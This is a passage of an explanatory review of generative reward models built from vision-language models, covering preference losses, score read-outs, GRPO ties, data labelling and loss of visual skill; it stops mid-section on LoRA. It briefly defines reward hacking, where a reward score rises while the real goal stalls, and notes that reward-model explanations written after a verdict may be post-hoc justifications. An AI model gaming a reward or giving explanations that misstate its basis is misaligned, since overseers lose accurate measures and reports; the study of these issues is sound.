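# Generative reward models built from vision-language models, and their use in reinforcement learning

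## What is a generative reward model, and why build one from a vision-language model?

A generative reward model uses language to score another model's output. It writes a verdict or assigns probabilities to words such as "yes" and "no", and a program converts the result into a number. That number serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained towards those that scored well. When the output is a picture, a video or a robot's movements, the reward model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and produces text.

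Researchers train three kinds of system this way: image and video generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture or clip; multimodal assistants, which answer questions about pictures or videos; and robot controllers, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The model being trained is called the policy. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. For an image generator, the prompt is the state and the finished image is the action.

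### A reward without a formula

Some tasks have a built-in reward, such as the result of a chess game, but no formula determines whether an image fits its prompt or whether a robot has folded a shirt. Measures that bypass human judgement can be badly misleading. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a long-standing measure for image generators, compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones without using the prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people judge the output of nine image generators and found a correlation of −0.900 between the human ranking and the FID ranking. One likely cause is a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. Turning it up worsens FID, but people usually find the results more pleasing.

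A policy in training produces new images at every step, and each one needs a score. People can judge images, but slowly. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) spent two months collecting 136,892 comparisons with the help of a professional annotation company. Lee and colleagues say that robotics researchers either label each attempt by hand or write reward functions that break easily and need lengthy trial and error to tune.

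To avoid this, researchers collect human judgements once and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. They then use its scores in place of further human judgements.

Most of the judgements are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output a person preferred. Kirstain and colleagues gathered theirs through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

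To turn pairs into scores, most reward models rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ given input $x$, with $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The probability of the human choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

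The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the preferred image scores 2 points above the rejected one. The probability of the human choice is then 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the preferred image instead scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, and training raises the preferred score relative to the other. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) links this arbitrary offset to difficulties in the reinforcement learning that follows.

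The labels are also noisy. Two annotators of the ImageReward data agreed on about 65% of pairs, so a reward model that predicts human choices 65 or 70% of the time may be doing about as well as another person would. Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model, PickScore, on their data and tested it with a measure that gives partial credit for ties. PickScore scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing.

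With a reward model in hand, fine-tuning usually pursues this goal:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution of outputs moves away from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the goal in this form for image generators, and Mahan and colleagues do so for text. The penalty is common but optional. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal for its robot policies as expected reward alone.

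Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises but performance on the real goal stays flat or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Encoders, regression layers and verdicts in words

The image reward models of 2023 started from encoders. CLIP, the best known, has one network that turns a text into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an image. It is trained on captioned images to bring matching texts and images close together. PickScore is CLIP after further training on preference pairs, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs. The score is the inner product of the two lists, multiplied by a learned constant. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used a similar method with 798,090 human choices. ImageReward starts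 from BLIP, a related model that combines text and image features, and adds a small network to compute the score. Xu and colleagues preferred BLIP because it predicted 65.1% of human choices, compared with 63.0% for CLIP trained on the same data.

Robotics researchers tried CLIP too, without any preference data. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defined each task with one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and used CLIP to provide the reward. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. The paper uses the term "vision-language model" for CLIP, although CLIP produces no text.

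Encoders are poor at capturing how the things in an image relate to one another. Su and colleagues showed this by holding an image fixed and checking whether a reward model scored the correct caption above a wrong one. On captions about where objects stand, PickScore was right 50.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, was right 97.0% of the time when scored by its probability of answering "Yes" to whether the image was a good depiction of the caption. A reward model has to distinguish above from below to be of much use for prompts that mention either, and this is the clearest reason to build one from a vision-language model.

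One option is a regression reward model, which keeps the older training method but replaces the encoder with a vision-language model and adds an output layer that returns a number directly. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) built one from Qwen2-VL and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. The model's added layers return a mean and a spread instead of a single score, which reduces the effect of pairs that annotators labelled inconsistently.

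VisionReward sits awkwardly in this history. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, class it as a regression model, but Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, describe something closer to a questionnaire. Their vision-language model answers 61 yes/no questions about an image, or 64 about a video. The reward is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{"yes"}]$$

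The weights $w_i$ come from a logistic regression on human preference pairs, but the model itself has no regression layer and answers in words. VisionReward is therefore a hybrid, and the paper lists it among generative models in its results.

Generative reward models omit the added layer. Researchers developed the idea for text before applying it to images. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about solutions to mathematics problems, and used its probability of "Yes" as the score. A few months later, Mahan and colleagues trained a language model to name the better of two responses and compared it with a Bradley-Terry model built from the same starting point. On data like the training data, both models chose the better response 73 to 74% of the time.

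The difference appeared on unfamiliar material. After training on mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance on the reasoning questions of a separate benchmark, while a generative model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing scored 87.2%. A generative model that chose without writing anything first scored 70.8%, below the untrained model's 76.6% when prompted to reason. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the written reasoning, and less from the change of output format. Mahan and colleagues left both images and reward hacking to future work.

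Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to images and video in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. They trained their model, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 examples to judge generated images and videos, as well as an assistant's answers about them, by scoring one output or picking the better of two. They then used UnifiedReward to sort other models' outputs into preference pairs, and trained those models on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a reward model's scores during training.

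RewardDance used a generative reward model in reinforcement learning. The model is given a new image and a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new one is better. Its versions range from 1 to 26 billion parameters. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu and colleagues also added no reward layer to their model for robots. The model writes its judgement as text, and a simple program extracts the number.

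Terminology varies between papers. Many authors call regression reward models "discriminative". The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a model as generative whether its score comes from a written critique or from the probabilities of particular words.

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, March 2026) describes the generative approach as the new standard for multimodal reward models, and *Think Before You Score* (2026) compares several generative reward models for image generation and editing. Researchers still develop regression models, too. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) presents a new one and describes such models as simple and computationally efficient, though their scores are hard to interpret.

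### The case for judging in words

Pretraining teaches a vision-language model to predict the next word from the images and words before it, so what the model learns about objects, positions and style affects its choice of words. A new regression layer starts untrained and must learn from preference data how to turn the model's internal state into a score. Asking the model a question such as "Is this a good image of a red cube on a blue ball?" uses the output layer it already has. The model can therefore judge images to some extent before preference training begins, and the training has less to change. It can also take written criteria and give reasons for its judgments. Wang and colleagues describe UnifiedReward as adding the skill of assessment to visual comprehension that the model already had.

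The training loss makes the fit concrete. Let $s$ be a text that holds the instruction, the input and two outputs, and let $l$ be "A" or "B", whichever output people preferred. In the form that Wang and colleagues give in *MSRL*, the model with parameters $\phi$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(l \mid s)\big]$$

This is the ordinary next-word loss, with the human verdict as the next word. However, the loss may not be what matters. Wu and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry loss for a mismatch with next-word prediction, but the version of RewardDance that scores one image at a time trains with that same loss, applied to the probability of "yes". This version differs from a regression model because it lacks the extra layer that a regression model has.

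This argument is still a hypothesis, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, and their test of it produced mixed results. A model they trained through its probability of "Yes" kept more of its visual understanding than one with a regression layer, but predicted human preferences about 2 percentage points less accurately.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, raise different objections to generative reward models. They argue that next-word training favours coherent critiques, whereas human feedback usually consists of comparisons without explanations, and that generating a critique for every output makes reinforcement learning slow and expensive. Their model learns from written critiques but scores outputs with a regression layer. It reached 85.1% on a benchmark of image-editing preferences, compared with 79.2% when trained without the critiques and 69.0% for EditScore,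 a generative judge. Training on written critiques can evidently improve a reward model even when it does not generate its score as text.

"Alignment" has two meanings here. Usually, a reward model is called aligned when its scores agree with human judgement, and fully aligned only if they keep agreeing while a policy trains against them. When Wu and colleagues write that RewardDance "intrinsically aligns reward objectives with VLM architectures", they mean that the reward objective fits the next-word prediction the model learned in pretraining. A model can be aligned in either sense without the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering "Yes" or "No" with no preference training, fits next-word prediction perfectly, but Su and colleagues found that it matched human choices on only 56.6% of ImageReward's test pairs. HPSv3, which uses a regression layer instead, matched them on 66.8%.

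## How does a model that produces text yield a numerical reward?

A vision-language model computes numbers before it produces any text. Given an image and some words, it assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{input}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

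The software then picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the input and repeats the process. A program can take a reward from the finished text or from the token probabilities. Researchers use five main methods, or read-outs.

### The probability of "yes"

In the simplest read-out, a program shows the model one image, asks whether it fits the prompt, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. For a prompt $x$, an image $y$ and a question $q(x)$ built from the prompt,

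$$R_{\text{yes}}(x,y) = p(\text{"Yes"} \mid y,\, q(x))$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. In *Uniworld-V2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version for image editing that ignores every token except "Yes" and "No". Its reward is $\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

This read-out began as a way to check captions. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) breaks a caption into several yes/no questions about the image and averages the probabilities of "yes". *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) replaces these with one question about the whole caption, such as "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?" The resulting measure, VQAScore, requires no text generation because the program supplies the answer "Yes" and looks up its probability. *DEPICT* (2026) still uses that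 question for one part of its score.

RewardDance applies the same idea to a new image and a reference. Wu and colleagues obtain the reference by generating several candidates for the prompt and having the reward model pick out the best. An instruction $i$ lists criteria, such as whether the objects and the style match the prompt, and asks "Is image 2 better than image 1?" The reward is

$$R_{\text{cmp}}(x, y_{\text{ref}}, y) = p(\text{"yes"} \mid y_{\text{ref}},\, y,\, x,\, i)$$

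This number also lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on the reference, so a good image can score low if its reference is better.

### Scores from 1 to 5

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe reward models that answer with a score from 1 to 5. Their program multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected score:

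$$R_{\text{exp}}(x,y) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s \mid x, y)$$

The alternative is to let the model write its score and have a parser, a small program that searches text for a fixed pattern, extract the number. If $T$ is the text that the model writes,

$$R_{\text{text}}(x,y) = \text{Parse}(T)$$

Parsing requires only text, so it works even with a commercial model that returns nothing else. The text can also be a verdict. In *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini checks each generated image against a rubric (a list of criteria) and writes only "1" or "0" for each criterion.

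Suppose a model judges two images made from the same prompt and gives the five scores these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.70 |
| Image B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.00 |

If the software always picks the most probable token, both images get a written score of 4. The expected score for image A is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70, and the same calculation for image B gives 4.00. The model assigns a higher probability to A being mediocre, but the written score doesn't show this.

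Software often draws the token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. That breaks some ties but adds noise. With these numbers, B would score higher than A 40.5% of the time, the two would tie 32%, and A would score higher 28%. The average of many draws would approach the expected score, which can be computed directly from the probabilities.

### Why ties matter

Many of the training methods in this field compare outputs for the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of images for one prompt, and each image receives an advantage:

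$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the images score 4, every difference from the average is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to $\sigma_R$ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) With the expected scores 3.70 and 4.00, the average is 3.85 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1.

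Coarse rewards cause the same trouble when success is rare. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) trains a model to edit an image over three turns. One of the rewards it tests is 1 if all three edits succeed and 0 otherwise. If each edit independently succeeds half the time, only one attempt in eight gets a nonzero reward. Training with this reward made the policy worse, while averaging a score from 1 to 5 for each turn gave the largest and steadiest improvement.

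Finer scores help only if the differences between them reflect differences in image quality. Dividing by the standard deviation gives two images advantages of −1 and +1 whether their rewards differ by 0.3 or by 0.0003. Li and colleagues met this problem with easy instructions such as "change the car to red", where nearly every edit succeeds and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Their program discards a group when its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.9 and its standard deviation is below 0.05. This filter raised the policy's score on an editing benchmark only slightly, from 7.74 to 7.76. Before training, Xu and colleagues similarly drop prompts whose best and worst images get nearly the same reward.

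There is some evidence that the finer scores carry information. Li and colleagues collected human judgements of 800 edited images and checked how often each scoring method ranked a pair of images as people did. Written scores matched human preferences on 60.8% of pairs, the probability of "Yes" on 67.0%, and the expected score on 74.7%. Ties probably explain part of the gap, since tied scores cannot match a human preference for one image.

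### The likelihood of the prompt

The fifth read-out dispenses with the judgement altogether. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, give a vision-language model the generated image and the request "Describe this image in detail." Instead of letting the model write a description, their program feeds it the original prompt, one token after another, and records how probable the model found each token. The reward is the average log-probability over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

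$$R_{\text{echo}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, y,\, q)$$

Here $q$ is the request and $x_{<t}$ the prompt tokens before $x_t$. Suppose the prompt is "two black cats" and, for an image of two black cats, the model gives the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The reward is then −0.61. If the image shows five black cats and the probability of "two" drops to 0.05, the reward falls to −1.38. The method needs no preference labels and no reward-model training, because pretraining already taught the model to predict text that matches an image.

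In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked that the drop in probability falls on the word that the image contradicts. When the prompt asked for two cats and the image showed five, the probability of "Two" changed most. When the image showed a chair instead of a guitar, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply. They tested only four pairs of images for each kind of error.

Some words are easy to predict whatever the image shows. Subtracting $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the prompt without any image, would correct for this, but Huang and colleagues point out that the correction is unnecessary when training compares images within a group. All the images in a group share one prompt, so the term is the same for each and cancels when training subtracts the group's average, though rewards for different prompts still can't be compared.

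In a long prompt, a single word also has little effect on the average log-probability. With 300 tokens, making one word ten times less probable lowers the average by only 0.008. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies that difference, but random variation in the other words can still obscure it. Huang and colleagues tried normalising each token separately before averaging and found no consistent benefit.

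To test PromptEcho, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B caption about 100,000 images, then used the captions as prompts to fine-tune the image generator Z-Image. The same model, unchanged, supplied the reward. For comparison, they trained another version of Z-Image with scores that Qwen3-VL-32B wrote out. They tested both versions on three public benchmarks of prompt following and on 2,000 held-out captions, for which Gemini 3 Flash judged which of two images followed the caption better.

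| Test | Z-Image before training | Trained on written scores | Trained on prompt likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out captions: wins / losses / ties against Z-Image | – | 28.0 / 31.3 / 40.8% | 61.5 / 34.7 / 3.8% |
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 86.86 | 87.92 |
| TIIFBench, short prompts | 84.91 | 82.40 | 88.50 |
| TIIFBench, long prompts | 83.16 | 84.64 | 88.94 |

A second generator, QwenImage-2512, also improved with prompt likelihood as the reward, winning 53.3% of comparisons with its untrained version and losing 37.0%. Liu and colleagues blame the failure of written scores on ties, since the reward model often gave every image in a group the same score. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on written scores did change, losing 13 points in one category of DPG-Bench. Random variation in the written scores may have caused that drop.

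The experiment compares prompt likelihood only with the coarsest read-out, so we can't tell from it whether another fine-grained score would have done as well. Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by training a different generator, BAGEL, with three rewards. Its GenEval score was 84.0 before training. It fell to 77.7 with written scores and to 83.1 with the probability of "yes", but rose to 89.5 with prompt likelihood. A fine-grained score is therefore not enough by itself. The problem may be asking one broad question about the whole prompt, because a reward that splits the prompt into many small questions reached 88.0 with the same training algorithm. Neither experiment included the expected score, which agreed best with human judgments in the editing test.

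BAGEL is a unified model, meaning that it both interprets and generates images. Such a model can score its own pictures, and BAGEL did so in the run that reached 89.5. With Qwen3-VL-30B as the outside judge, it reached 88.3. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, trained another unified model, X-Omni, in the same way, using 50,000 text prompts and no outside images. Their reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

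$$R_{\text{geo}}(x,y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, y)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Taking the logarithm gives the same average log-probability that PromptEcho uses, apart from the request $q$. The logarithm preserves the ranking of images within a group but changes the gaps between their scores. X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. A weaker version of the model, which interpreted images slightly better but scored only 0.21 on GenEval, more than doubled its score. This fits the idea that self-scoring works by teaching the model to draw what it can already recognise.

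Prompt likelihood rewards only what the prompt mentions. For example, Huang and colleagues point out that "hot coffee" implies steam but doesn't mention it. The reward also doesn't directly measure beauty or safety. Liu and colleagues add that it can fail where the vision-language model lacks expertise, such as in judging photographic style, and that it doesn't use the model's ability to reason in writing.

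### Choosing a read-out

| Read-out | Granularity | Work per judgement | Differentiable? | Can a person inspect the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" about one image | Continuous, 0 to 1 | One pass, one image | Yes | No |
| "Yes" to a comparison | Continuous, 0 to 1 | One pass, two images, plus finding a reference | Yes | Only if the model goes on to write one |
| Expected score | Continuous, 1 to 5 | One pass, if the score comes first | Yes, if the score comes first | Only if the model also writes one |
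| Written score or verdict | A few fixed values | One pass per token written | No | Yes, if the model writes one |
| Likelihood of the prompt | Continuous, 0 or below | One pass over the image and prompt | Yes | No, but the score of each word shows where the mismatch lies |

A model that writes only "4" needs about one pass, which is one run of the input through the model. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning as well takes about 200 more passes, one after another. Training can hide some of this delay. Xu and colleagues run their reward models on separate servers and collect the scores in the background while the main computation continues.

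A reward is differentiable if it changes smoothly with small changes to the image, so its gradient can be used to find changes that would raise it. Probabilities are differentiable, but scores parsed from a chosen token are not. GRPO needs only the scores, so it works with any of the read-outs. Wu and colleagues need a probability because they train their image generators with ReFL, which passes gradients from the frozen reward model back into the generator.

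### When the verdict comes before the reasons

RewardDance can output reasons along with its verdicts. Wu and colleagues trained it on explanations from a larger model in two formats. One gives "yes" or "no" and then the reasons, and the other gives the reasons first. They use the verdict-first format during fine-tuning to save compute. The probability of "yes" is available at the first output token, so the program can stop before generating the reasons.

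That order limits what the reasons can explain. Let $s$ be the input, $v$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. A model that writes the verdict first produces the two with probability

$$p(v, e \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\; p(e \mid v, s)$$

The reward is $p(v \mid s)$ for $v$ = "yes", which does not include $e$. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers "Yes" and then explains that the prompt asked for a dog with white ears, which only the second image shows. The ears may well have determined the answer, but the model wrote the explanation after answering, so it could be a plausible justification for a choice made on other grounds.

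The reward model's explanations are better read as hypotheses about its judgements, though Wu and colleagues say they make those judgements interpretable. A researcher could test such a hypothesis by changing the colour of the ears and checking whether the probability of "yes" falls. If the model writes its reasons first, they become part of the input for the verdict and can influence it, but the verdict may still depend on something in the image that the reasons leave out.

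## How is the model taught human preferences, and what does that training damage?

Before preference training, a vision-language model can describe an image well but is poor at predicting which of two images people will prefer. Researchers teach it by fine-tuning on preference pairs, human ratings, or scores from a stronger model. This improves its predictions but can weaken the visual understanding that made it a good candidate for a judge.

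### Pairs, ratings and distilled scores

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each preference pair. Each annotator first had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the annotators agreed strongly (a confidence level above 95%). They also used existing choices from Midjourney, a commercial image generator whose users pick a favourite from four images. Strict filtering removes noise, but it probably also removes close calls, which are common among a good generator's images.

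A rating describes one image by itself. Xu and colleagues, who built the reward models for Qwen-Image-2.0, asked annotators to rate images from 1 to 5 on quality and on freedom from visible AI errors. The training loss is the squared difference between the model's expected score $R(x,y)$ and the human rating $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \sum_{(x,y,s)} \big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

If the human rating is 4 and the expected score is 3.7, the loss is 0.09. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss ties scores to the human rating scale, so adding a constant to every score changes the loss.

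Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairs, then fine-tuned an image generator with each. They judged that the ratings led to better images with fewer flaws, but they support this only with sample pictures. The annotators' instructions also differed, so the label format may not explain the whole difference. Those comparing pairs had to prioritize fit to the prompt, then distortions, then texture and beauty.

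*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings with comparisons. Annotators score each image in half-point steps for fit to the prompt, realism, beauty and physical plausibility, using a guide with 15 to 20 example images for every whole-number score on each quality. They then compare images that have the same prompt and rough score, and move one up or down by half a point if they can tell them apart. The guide's pictures alone would take about 307,200 tokens, too many to give a reward model with every image, so the model has to learn the standard from the scores.

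Jin and colleagues first trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write out its reasoning and then give a probability to each score. They then used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, to train a model with 9 billion parameters to reproduce those probabilities without writing out the reasoning. The probabilities carry more information than a single label. For example, 60% for a score of 4 and 30% for a score of 3 also indicates that the image is a borderline case. On Jin and colleagues' own test set, the large model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the small one 88.6%.

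Supervised fine-tuning of a generative reward model uses the ordinary next-word loss, with the correct verdict as the next word. For a model that answers "Yes" or "No" about one output at a time, a preference pair becomes two examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{"Yes"} \mid x, y_w) + \log p(\text{"No"} \mid x, y_l)\big]$$

This treats the rejected output as bad, although it may only be slightly worse than the other one.

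A preference label also doesn't give the reason for the choice. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in judges of text. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often pick the right one after writing an unreliable critique. Training that checks only the verdict then reinforces the critique too. Li and colleagues added 12,000 examples with human critiques to 48,000 with only a preference label. They used the human critiques to train a second model, which checks the judge's critiques during training.

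### When models label their own training data

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a vision-language model produce the training data for another one. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *VL-GENRM* that this is circular, because training a strong judge requires good data, which takes a strong model to produce. If the labelling model hallucinates a detail, such as a bicycle that isn't in the picture, the judge may learn to accept it.

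Their remedy uses object detectors, which are separate vision programs that locate objects in an image. The data starts with about 10,000 questions about pictures, each paired with a good answer. A weak vision-language model writes a second answer to each question, meant to serve as the bad one. A program then compares the objects mentioned in this answer with those the detectors find. If the answer mentions an object that the detectors did not find, it stays in the data as a bad answer.

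The other answers might be correct, so a stronger vision-language model checks them. If one is roughly right, a language model replaces it with a copy of the good answer with two objects changed. A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model then writes a critique of each answer, using the detected objects as a guide. The judge learns to write a critique and then answer "Yes" or "No".

Zhang and colleagues tested the steps separately on VLRewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge chooses the better of two answers about an image. The table gives overall accuracy for two starting models.

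| Training data | Qwen-VL-7B | InternVL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without the object check | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Checked pairs | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Checked pairs with step-by-step justifications | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| Checked pairs with critiques | 70.9% | 71.4% |

The object check helped one model by 5.5 points and the other by only 0.6, while critiques helped both by about 3.5 points. Justifications hurt both, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues told the large model whether an answer was good and asked it to explain why. For the critiques, they asked it only to point out obvious and important errors. Some circularity remains, since a vision-language model still writes the critiques and the detectors can correct it only about which objects are present.

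Two further rounds of training on its own best critiques raised the Qwen judge's accuracy on hallucination questions from 78.5% to 83.6%, but lowered its accuracy on reasoning questions from 62.3% to 57.9%. Hallucination questions make up about 60% of the benchmark, so the overall score still rose, to 72.6%. Before any training, the same model scored 69.8% on the reasoning questions when prompted to act as a judge. That suggests a substantial loss, though its size is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports 51.1% for an untrained Qwen2-VL-7B.

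### Preference pairs without annotators

Kandinsky Lab, which develops image and video generators, made preference pairs without annotators or a labelling model (*Kandinsky 5.0*, 2025). Its researchers assumed that real images from the supervised fine-tuning set are best, followed by images from the fine-tuned generator, then images from the pretrained one. Any two images from different levels then form a labelled pair.

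They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pairs to answer whether the first image is better than the second, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. As training continued, the scores on held-out pairs became nearly identical. A policy can learn little from a reward that barely varies, so the researchers monitored the spread of scores and chose the model from step 1,300.

The method requires few resources, and its reported results are very good. However, the labels record where an image came from, which is only a proxy for its quality. A reward model could predict most labels correctly by detecting the texture typical of generated images, without checking whether the image fits the prompt.

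### Fixing the image and varying the caption

Human preference pairs allow similar shortcuts. Two images made from one prompt usually differ in sharpness, lighting and style as well as content, so a reward model can often predict which one people preferred without identifying what either image shows. A test built from such pairs won't reveal the problem.

The test that Su and colleagues ran on PickScore removes this shortcut. If $x_w$ is the correct caption for an image $y$ and $x_l$ is a wrong one, the model passes when

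$$r(x_w, y) > r(x_l, y)$$

Both captions are paired with the same image, so its sharpness and style can't affect the result. Su and colleagues built the test from existing benchmarks of visual understanding. In Winoground, for instance, the two captions mention the same things in different arrangements, as in "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". WhatsUp tests positions, such as whether one object is above or below another.

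They compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as HPSv3's base model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they used its probability of "Yes" as the score. Guessing would give 50% on every test.

| Test | What it varies | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | The image (human preferences) | 56.6 | 66.8 | +10.2 |
| Winoground | Arrangement of the same things | 83.4 | 66.9 | −16.6 |
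| SugarCrepe, add | An extra object or attribute | 98.3 | 79.9 | −18.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | A different object or attribute | 95.4 | 78.2 | −17.1 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | Attributes exchanged between objects | 95.7 | 72.1 | −23.5 |
| CVBench, relations | Positions | 89.2 | 79.1 | −10.2 |
| WhatsUp | Positions | 97.0 | 85.9 | −11.0 |
| CVBench, counting | Number of objects | 70.5 | 62.7 | −7.8 |
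| CountBench | Number of objects, up to ten | 85.9 | 87.2 | +1.2 |

(Because the scores are rounded, some changes differ by 0.1 from the gap between the scores shown.) HPSv3 predicts human preferences far better than the untrained model, but it is worse at nearly everything else. On added objects, it does worse than even ImageReward, the much smaller encoder model from 2023, which scored 96.1%.

The comparison is flawed because Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 from Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as their released training configuration confirms. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before preference training began.

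A controlled experiment by Su and colleagues avoids the problem. They added a regression layer to Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, and trained it on ImageReward's preference pairs. Its accuracy on human preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was on WhatsUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%. They repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2, a model of similar size but different design, and its visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. The training therefore did reduce visual accuracy in both models, though the loss for Qwen3-2B was about half as large as in the HPSv3 comparison.

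Even here, the output method changed along with the training, from answering "Yes" or "No" to using a new regression layer. Su and colleagues found that visual accuracy was lower early in training than later, and concluded that overfitting alone didn't explain the drop in accuracy. An untrained output layer would also produce that pattern, so some of the apparent forgetting may occur because the new layer hasn't yet learned to use the visual information in the model.

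### Three attempts to limit the loss

Su and colleagues tried three known ways to fine-tune a model without erasing its earlier abilities, all on Qwen3-2B and the ImageReward pairs.

The first was to change fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

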